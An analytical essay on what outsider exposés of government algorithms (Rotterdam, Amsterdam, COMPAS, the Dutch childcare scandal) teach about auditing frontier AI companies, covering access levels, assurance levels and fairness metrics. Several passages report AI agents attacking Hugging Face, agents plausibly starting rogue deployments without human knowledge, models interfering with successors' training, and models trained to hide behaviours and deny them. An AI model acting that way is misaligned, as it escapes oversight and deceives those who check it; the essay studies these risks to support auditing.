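# What exposés of government algorithms teach about outside scrutiny of advanced AI

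## Background: government algorithms and outside checks on AI companies

Public authorities in many countries use algorithms to help decide whose welfare claims to investigate or assess which defendants are likely to reoffend. The people affected often do not know that an algorithm was involved, and the officials who act on its results may not know how it produced them. Much of what the public has learned about such systems comes from exposés, which are published investigations by outsiders that reveal how an algorithm works or whom it harms. Journalists, rights groups, academics and litigants have produced many of these since the mid-2010s.

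Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now presents a similar problem. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the companies' safety claims are accurate. Whether the government exposés hold lessons for this problem depends on how similar the two situations are.

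Both settings involve a developer, which builds an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it on or for people. When Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients, the city was the deployer, and the consultancy Accenture had helped develop the model. The split matters to anyone seeking information, because an agency can reply that the details belong to its supplier. A frontier AI company often fills both roles, selling its models to others and using them internally.

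### How a risk score is made

Rotterdam's system, which the city used from 2017 to 2021, is a good example because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and described in detail how it was built.

The city started with welfare recipients whom its staff had already investigated, and labelled each one "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Fraud" covered any breach of the rules, including honest mistakes. The city also held 315 pieces of information on each person, such as age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood and language skills, along with case workers' subjective assessments, some of them about physical appearance.

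Next, a computer program searched the past cases for patterns that separate the two labels. This step, called training, produced a model, which is a fixed procedure that turns one person's 315 values into one number. Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 small decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and a person's answers lead to a value. Each new tree corrects for errors left by the earlier ones. The model combines the 500 values and scales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

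A risk score has no effect on people until someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Rotterdam's officials ranked all benefit recipients by score, the city's code classed the top tenth as high risk, and about 1,000 people were investigated in an average year. Some had their bank statements or proof of address checked, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people some or all of their benefits.

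People made choices at each of these steps, and any of those choices can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. The past cases are especially suspect because a model of this kind learns only from people whom somebody chose to investigate. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's training data did not represent the city's welfare recipients as a whole. If earlier investigators had scrutinized some groups more closely than others, the model's predictions could reproduce that bias.

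Agencies also differ in how much human judgement they place between the score and the harm. In Rotterdam, a high score led to an investigation. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of qualified applicants and had an error rate of 93 percent, according to Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. At the Dutch tax authorities, a high score immediately suspended a parent's childcare benefit, and a civil servant then reviewed the file without seeing the information that had produced the score.

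### Who exposed these systems, and what they were after

In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, the best-known early exposé. It examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. Lighthouse Reports later investigated welfare systems across Europe. Its reporters filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to get the training data, model file and code (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). These requests, also called public-records requests, are legal demands that a public body release documents it holds. Rights groups have used them too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, spent several years requesting records from agencies about a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster and still does not know everything that goes into it.

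Litigants tend to want something narrower. The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba told Feathers that people who lose a benefit need to know why, because otherwise they have nothing to appeal against. Lawyers for the people MiDAS accused learned most of what they know about the system through lawsuits. Other litigants have challenged the system itself. A Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, admirers celebrated it because no earlier case anywhere had used human rights law to stop a digital welfare system.

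The Dutch childcare benefits scandal made the subject political. Over about a decade, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay tens of thousands of euros each, which drove families into bankruptcy, unemployment and divorce. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Unprecedented injustice*, and Mark Rutte's government stepped down the following month.

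The record of the affair supports a more modest claim than the common one that an algorithm ruined lives. In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a risk classification model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. The Dutch privacy regulator concluded in July 2020 that the benefits office had set up and used its whole system in a discriminatory way (AP 2020). But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the fullest account of the model in English, treats the model as a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Lighthouse Reports calls the extent of its role unclear, and the parliamentary inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles that used nationality. Much of the damage came from the rules and how officials applied them. For example, a missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received.

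The number of victims is disputed. The inquiry put it at around 10,000 families, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). The state has since compensated 44,000 people, but sources close to the scheme told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

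The scandal is better evidence about secrecy. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Parliament repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information, and the committee of inquiry had some of the same problems. Amnesty International found that journalists and oversight bodies could not learn anything meaningful about the model while it was in use.

### Audits, exposés and who lets the examiner in

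An audit is a systematic check of a system or an organisation against stated questions or standards. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that an auditor compares actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. It also observes that the work of journalists, academics and nonprofits does not usually count as auditing, although it has uncovered some of the most serious faults in deployed algorithms. The two kinds of work overlap, as when Lighthouse Reports ran systematic statistical tests on Rotterdam's model. But an auditor starts with a standard and may well report that the system meets it, whereas a reporter usually starts with a suspicion and often has no story to publish if it proves unfounded.

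Professional auditors classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner does the checking, and in a third-party audit, a body that is at least ostensibly independent does. Raji and colleagues concede that "third-party" is an imprecise term, since it can cover a consultancy that the audited company has chosen and paid.

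For frontier AI, it is more useful to classify scrutiny by who authorised it. An organisation's own staff carry out internal scrutiny. In commissioned scrutiny, the organisation chooses outsiders and gives them access on agreed terms. Uninvited scrutiny needs nobody's permission, and most of the government exposés were of this kind, even where an agency eventually cooperated. A regulator with legal powers is also uninvited, but it can compel answers.

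### Who examines frontier AI at the end of 2026

AI companies' staff run their own safety tests, and a small group of outside organisations also tests models, mostly on commission. OpenAI has arranged outside testing of early model versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes as outside testers of its models.

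These tests were narrow. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside evaluators have mostly examined models through external interfaces and before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. The gap became clear in 2026, when autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem arose well before there was a finished model, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

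Since the autumn, both companies have begun to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access inside the company is meant to come close to that of its staff. Anthropic has brought in METR, a nonprofit, and OpenAI has started a pilot with METR and three other organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) discloses that the company's other evaluators include Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's model.

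The US and British government institutes test AI models, though Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* is critical of the results. Regulators can also demand documents where a statute gives them the power. But the most prominent recent step in Washington was a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

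That leaves the press, the only outside examiner that regularly scrutinizes AI companies without their invitation. Journalists have obtained nothing like Rotterdam's model file from a frontier developer, but they can compare companies' promises with their practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported safety researchers' complaints that the pilot fell far short of that. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so for now a company's own promises are often the only standard available for judging it.

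### The argument from the government cases

The case for carrying lessons over from one field to the other has four steps:

1. Outsiders found serious faults in government algorithms that the operators had missed or kept quiet.
2. What the outsiders found depended on the access they had.
3. AI companies resemble those operators in the relevant ways.
4. So outsiders need the same conditions of scrutiny at AI companies.

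The first step has good support, with some qualifications. Outsiders have caught problems that even official testers overlooked. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after academics published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial systems, in 2018. It then found that some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Rotterdam is a weaker example, because the city says it suspended its model after its own checks had uncovered bias. Investigations that find nothing are also seldom published, so exposés are evidence that serious faults occur and that outsiders can find them, but not of how common those faults are.

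The second step, that what outsiders can find depends on what they can access, is almost obvious. Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's model and could test whether women scored higher than men, but it lacked the records needed to tell whether women broke the rules more often. It is harder to work out which kinds of access make which findings possible.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which requires AI companies to resemble government agencies in three ways: the organisation holds nearly all the evidence about its own system, it gains from a favourable account of that system, and the people who would bear the harm cannot check the account for themselves. On its face, this describes a frontier AI company about as well as it describes the Dutch tax authorities. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that AI developers' users and other affected parties carry risks they have little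 ability to scrutinise or contest.

There are four reasons to doubt the comparison. First, public-records laws cover documents held by public bodies, so a reporter can't use them to request internal test results from a private developer. Second, Rotterdam's model had one task, whereas a general-purpose model has many and is spreading through many sectors at once, so it is unclear what an outsider should measure it against. Third, when Anthropic withholds safety information that malicious actors could use, it has a stronger reason than a welfare office has for hiding a risk score. Fourth, the worst harms that people fear from advanced AI have not yet happened, so an investigator has no victims to interview and no outcomes to count.

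## What outsiders need to see: levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts an outsider's access to an AI system into levels, and later work on AI audits mostly uses the same terms. With black-box access, the outsider can only send inputs and see outputs. One bad output proves that a fault exists, but testing this way can't show that a fault is absent, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

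Grey-box access adds a limited view of a system's inner workings. For a language model, this might be the probability it gave to each possible next word. An auditor can then see how close the model came to a different answer and search for failures more efficiently.

White-box access lets the outsider inspect, run and alter the whole model. In a neural network, this covers the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a given input). An auditor can investigate why the model produced an output, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back. White-box access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be telling conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear.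 If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the activations, the chatbot would have no basis for that kind of flattery.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, internal tests and staff. It helps an auditor work out where a fault came from and whether the developer knew about it. Even the deepest tests of the model cannot settle whether the developer knew.

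An outsider can have one kind of access without the others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers investigating the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face worked at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the main model involved. The terms also mean different things in different fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that deploys someone else's model, and so has the logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what it included.

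### What each part of the Rotterdam system revealed

Rotterdam is a good case for comparing the levels because Lighthouse Reports obtained material from all of them, in stages. The city's first reply to its records request contained the model's training code, a list of the 315 variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations, and a handbook for data scientists. Lighthouse received the model file about a year later, after sometimes contentious negotiations. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds but later released it by accident.

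The documents were enough to show, without access to the model, that it predicted fraud poorly. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance curve for the reporters, was harsher and called the model "essentially random guessing".

The code contained a script for detecting bias. It checked whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the high-risk top tenth of scores. The handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. It took all three sources to establish this, because the code showed that someone had thought of the problem but only the city could confirm that the check was never run. The model file would not have revealed any of this, since it does not record which tests its builders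 skipped.

The training data revealed a different fault, which was that it included too few young people. Lighthouse Reports counted 52 people under the age of 27, or 0.4 percent of the total. Public figures put that age group at almost 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have included about 880. The model had learned from these few examples to score young people as more suspicious, and age was its most important variable, with nearly three times the influence of the next one.

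The model file let Lighthouse Reports run experiments. The reporters wanted to know whether the model treated people differently because of a trait or because of other things that tend to accompany it. Comparing real men and women cannot separate the two, since the women in the data might also be younger or speak better Dutch. So the reporters made two copies of the entire data set, changed everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and left everything else alone. They then ran both copies through the model, so that each person received two scores that could differ only because of gender.

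Statisticians call the standard behind this test controlled statistical parity. If *d* = 1 means that the model flags someone, *G* is the trait, and *C* is everything else about the person, the model meets the standard when

P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*).

In words, two people who are identical apart from the trait have the same chance of being flagged. Simple statistical parity leaves out *C* and compares the groups as they are.

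Rotterdam's model failed the controlled test on several traits. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when every record showed good Dutch. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. The largest gap came from changing several traits together. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man, and when the reporters changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than a quarter crossed the high-risk threshold.

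The two versions of the test sometimes gave very different answers. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data, but the ratio fell to 1.09 when the reporters changed only whether someone had one child, so having a child accounted for very little of the over-representation. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but almost 0.02 higher when gender was the only difference, because other traits had partly offset the effect of gender. Someone with only a list of real people and their scores would have overestimated the penalty for being a parent and underestimated the one for being a woman.

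The method has weaknesses. Changing one trait can create people who hardly exist, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and the model's score for them may not matter much. Some variables also depend on each other. Someone whose record says "not a parent" cannot have two children. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such rules by studying the code and the data, so even this experiment on the model relied on outside-the-box material. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data resembling the real data and mostly got similar results.

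Lighthouse Reports could not find out whether the model had flagged the right people, because the training data it received lacked the fraud labels. It therefore could not check whether women with a given score had broken the rules as often as men with the same score, or whether the model wrongly flagged one group more than another. Some of the gaps might have reflected real differences in how often people broke the rules. Even the labels would not have fully settled this, because of how the city had chosen its past cases. A fair test would have needed the results for people the city had picked at random, and Lighthouse Reports did not know which people those were.

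### What fuller access showed in Amsterdam

Amsterdam supplied much of what Rotterdam had withheld. The city had spent years developing Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications and referred suspicious ones to investigators. It used 15 pieces of information, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city complied at once when reporters asked for the records in January 2023, disclosing several versions of the model along with the code and documentation.

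European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records. So the reporters wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this was the first arrangement of its kind that the newsroom knew of.

The totals showed how often the model had been right and wrong about each group, so the reporters could apply several definitions of fairness, which gave conflicting results. The first version of Smart Check flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But 40 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 percent of those on non-Dutch applicants. In Rotterdam, the reporters could compare only how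 often the model flagged each group, so they could not have known whether another reasonable measure gave the opposite result.

The city aimed for an equal share of wrongly flagged people in each group, but the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. City staff almost closed the gap by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, they made the non-Western cases count for less and the Western cases for more, and they did the reverse among those who had not.

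Then the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flags, but it has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. The city stopped the pilot that November.

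Amsterdam's staff found the reversal themselves, but the outsiders confirmed the city's main results and found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city told the reporters that it had not looked at this, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The reweighting had widened the gap for full-time parents.

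The disclosures also made it possible to compare the model with the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. The city had tested those caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers.

Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, failed even though the city's officials took more care than Rotterdam's, who left their script unused. Amsterdam's officials picked a type of model that people can interpret, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and tested repeatedly for bias. An outsider needed results from real applicants to see the failure, because the documents written before the pilot were encouraging. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process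 on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than staff at spotting applications to investigate. The entry still made both claims after an update in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had undercut them, although it does list the system as out of use.

The Amsterdam arrangement required Lighthouse Reports to trust the city, because officials ran the tests out of the reporters' sight and could have returned false numbers. The reporters saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. But the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the reporters had no way to find out why.

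### The same levels at a frontier AI company

A frontier model's weights are the counterpart of Rotterdam's model file. A company can let an auditor study them without handing them over, by allowing the auditor to run any analysis on the company's servers while preventing copying. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

A frontier company also has several versions of each model, and an auditor who sees only the one on sale may miss a great deal. Brundage and colleagues recommend access to versions without safety guardrails, because these show what a malicious user could do if the guardrails failed. Early versions matter too, because Apollo Research warns that long before a model is released to the public, if it has the wrong goals, it might interfere with the training of its successor or start running inside the company without permission.

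Many language models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer. The Rotterdam case had no equivalent. An auditor who can read the raw text may find a plan that the final answer does not mention. But the text can also mislead: Casper and colleagues point out that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions.

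The remaining material is outside the box, where the parallel with the welfare cases is close. Training records might reveal a gap like Rotterdam's missing young people. Internal test results, incident reports and logs of decisions might reveal a check that nobody ran, or one whose result the company ignored. Records of computing use can help show whether the company has trained an undisclosed model. Interviews let an auditor compare written procedures with what staff do.

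Some companies have already given outsiders part of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Tests of a public product could not have produced this finding, because it concerns both the agents and the companies' monitoring of them.

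### How much an auditor has to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions of a model, reasoning traces, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
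| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal communications, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
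| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on computing hardware, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 already achievable and suggested that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. It considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, but suggested that both could be in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, start at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and rise to several million dollars a year at the highest level.

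An auditor at AAL-1 mostly trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat.

The two Dutch investigations show that an auditor can learn more but also have to take more on trust. Lighthouse Reports answered more questions in Amsterdam than in Rotterdam, but it relied on the city for the crucial numbers, whereas in Rotterdam it ran the model itself. Trusting Amsterdam was a reasonable risk because the city had volunteered its failures. It would be much riskier to trust a company whose next product launch depended on the result.

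### Is it worth looking inside a large neural network?

White-box access is the hardest kind to obtain. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) presents it as the level that allows the most accurate evaluations. A sceptic can reply that this might be true of decision trees, whose rules a person can read, but that a neural network's weights are just a huge collection of numbers. On this view, an auditor with white-box access to a frontier model would learn far less than one with the same access to Rotterdam's model.

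The sceptic is partly wrong about Rotterdam. The two-copies test sends in inputs and compares outputs without examining the model's decision trees. Anyone with unlimited black-box access could do this, although Lighthouse Reports described its work as taking the algorithm apart from the inside. Few outsiders would have realistic profiles to test or know all 315 variables, but Lighthouse Reports got both from outside the model.

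Recent experiments suggest that the sceptic is often right about neural networks. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to avoid confessing it. They then had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviour with different tools. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58 percent, was a black-box one that used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model being tested to continue. White-box tools gave a modest improvement on the easier models, from 40 to 47 percent on average, and almost none on many of the others. One white-box tool, which tried to push the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22 percent.

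These results come from the tools of early 2026, used by one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by current standards. The researchers found that it sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had given it. The best-performing black-box tools also needed control over the exact format of the text that reached the model being tested, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. Still, access to the activations did not make the hidden behaviours easy to find.

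Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested something closer to the Rotterdam problem. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients, including one trained on records that omitted many deaths among older women who farmed. They asked GPT-6 Astra to find such flaws. When it had to read the weights without tools, it became unreliable once a network had a few thousand weights. When it could run calculations, it found the neglected group in all six attempts, and across the experiments it did as well with only the network's predictions as with the weights. The largest network had 38,401 weights and only 20 inputs, so an auditor could explore it thoroughly from outside. A frontier model has a vastly larger range of possible inputs, so the result may not hold there.

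Goyal and colleagues offer the best guide to when internal access is worth having, because they varied it separately from the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. Internal access barely helped in measuring the gap in how a model treats two groups, which was the main question in Rotterdam. It reduced the error in the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by up to 0.10. This makes sense, since the gap is a difference in the model's outputs.

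The results were different in another experiment, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions could not detect this better than chance, however many queries or however much computing power they had. Each additional level of access to the model's internals generally helped, because faking all the intermediate values that lead to an answer would be much harder than swapping the answer itself. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the experiment is better evidence that this access helps than of how much it helps.

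The team also tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to activations from the layer closest to the output helped a lot, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average. A detector with that one layer and 100 examples did slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But the detectors were trained on models that were following instructions to lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie and only 0.67 on kinds that were not in their training data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An auditor looking for a frontier model's own deceptions would also be looking for kinds the detector had not been trained on.

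So the objection is strong when the auditor wants to know how a model behaves and can query it freely. It is much weaker when the auditor has reason to doubt the answers, as Lighthouse Reports might have had in Amsterdam if the city had been less cooperative. It also does not apply to access to training data, internal tests or staff, since these are no harder to understand when the model is a neural network. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to outside queries did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show how much of its advantage came from the weights.

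## What tests of outputs can and cannot show

An outsider who can't see inside a system can still judge it by its results in two ways. Outcome analysis uses records of whom the system selected and what happened to them afterwards. Black-box querying tries new inputs on a working system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) similarly distinguishes retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour, from prospective audits, which can also test situations that have not come up yet.

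ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants, was an outcome analysis. Outside testers of frontier AI mostly send queries.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica had no access to the COMPAS model, so it compared the scores with what defendants later did. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. A records request gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75 percent.

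COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk, and it counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested for a new crime within two years. For the two largest groups, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
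| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants (805 of 1,795) had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

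Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected that measure of bias. It instead compared how often black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. In ProPublica's own table, 63 percent of those black defendants and 59 percent of those white defendants did, so a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians call this standard "predictive parity."

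Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two results go together. The argument needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who got a low score.
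- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who got a higher-risk score.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

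Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of the people a tool flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool misses 35 percent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). If half of the first group reoffend, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 43 percent. If 40 percent of the second group reoffend, the first term, which is the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, falls to 0.67 and the false positive rate is about 29 percent. The tool has the same PPV and FNR for both groups, but non-reoffenders in the first group are one and a half times as likely to be flagged.

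The base rates in Broward County were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so predictive parity made some gap in the error rates unavoidable. Chouldechova calculated that the tool would have to give low scores to about 70 percent of black reoffenders to match black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants while keeping the PPVs equal. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Amsterdam's conflicting fairness results, described earlier, involved the same kind of trade-off.

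The identity weakens the inference from ProPublica's work that unequal error rates must come from a defect in the tool. But if judges are harsher on people with high scores, the gap still harms black defendants who would not have reoffended. Outcome analysis measured the gap, but people still had to decide which errors matter most when someone's liberty is at stake.

Comparing the scores could not establish why they differed. ProPublica tried to narrow down the reason with a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. After adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, it found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. But this adjustment depends on assumptions about how each factor affects the score, and the reporters could not check those against the formula.

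ProPublica published its data, which let others find its mistakes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important one in the data sets on reoffending within two years. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its own cut-off date should have excluded, which made the base rates too high. The false positive and false negative rates remained valid, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome.

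### Cases that nobody looked for

ProPublica's table records arrests, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, comparing the groups' error rates can mislead.

In welfare fraud the gap is wider, since officials usually learn whether a claim was correct only if they investigate it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 100 people who have broken the rules. If officials investigate a random 40 percent of the first group and a random 10 percent of the second, they will find about 40 cases in the first and 10 in the second. Anyone who counts the claimants who weren't investigated as innocent will conclude that the first group breaks the rules four times as often.

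The same records can make a perfect model look inaccurate and biased. A model that flags exactly the 100 rule-breakers in each group would appear, from the records, to have wrongly flagged 60 people in the first group and 90 in the second.

In this example, the error is easy to correct by dividing the cases found by the number of people investigated, which gives the correct rate of 10 percent for both groups. But this works only because officials chose whom to investigate at random. If they had picked the 100 people in the second group based on tip-offs, they might have found 30 cases. Dividing by the number investigated would then give 30 percent, and dividing by the whole group would give 3 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

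The solution is to investigate a random sample of everyone, whatever their score. The sample shows how common rule-breaking is in each group, including among people the model would never have flagged. The drawback is that officials must investigate people they have no reason to suspect. Lighthouse Reports had a usable random sample in Sweden but not in Rotterdam.

### A random sample in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of nearly constant refusals by the agency, which even declined to release information it had already published. The newsroom and its partner, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, eventually got data from the agency's supervisory body, which had used the data for a critical report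 in 2018.

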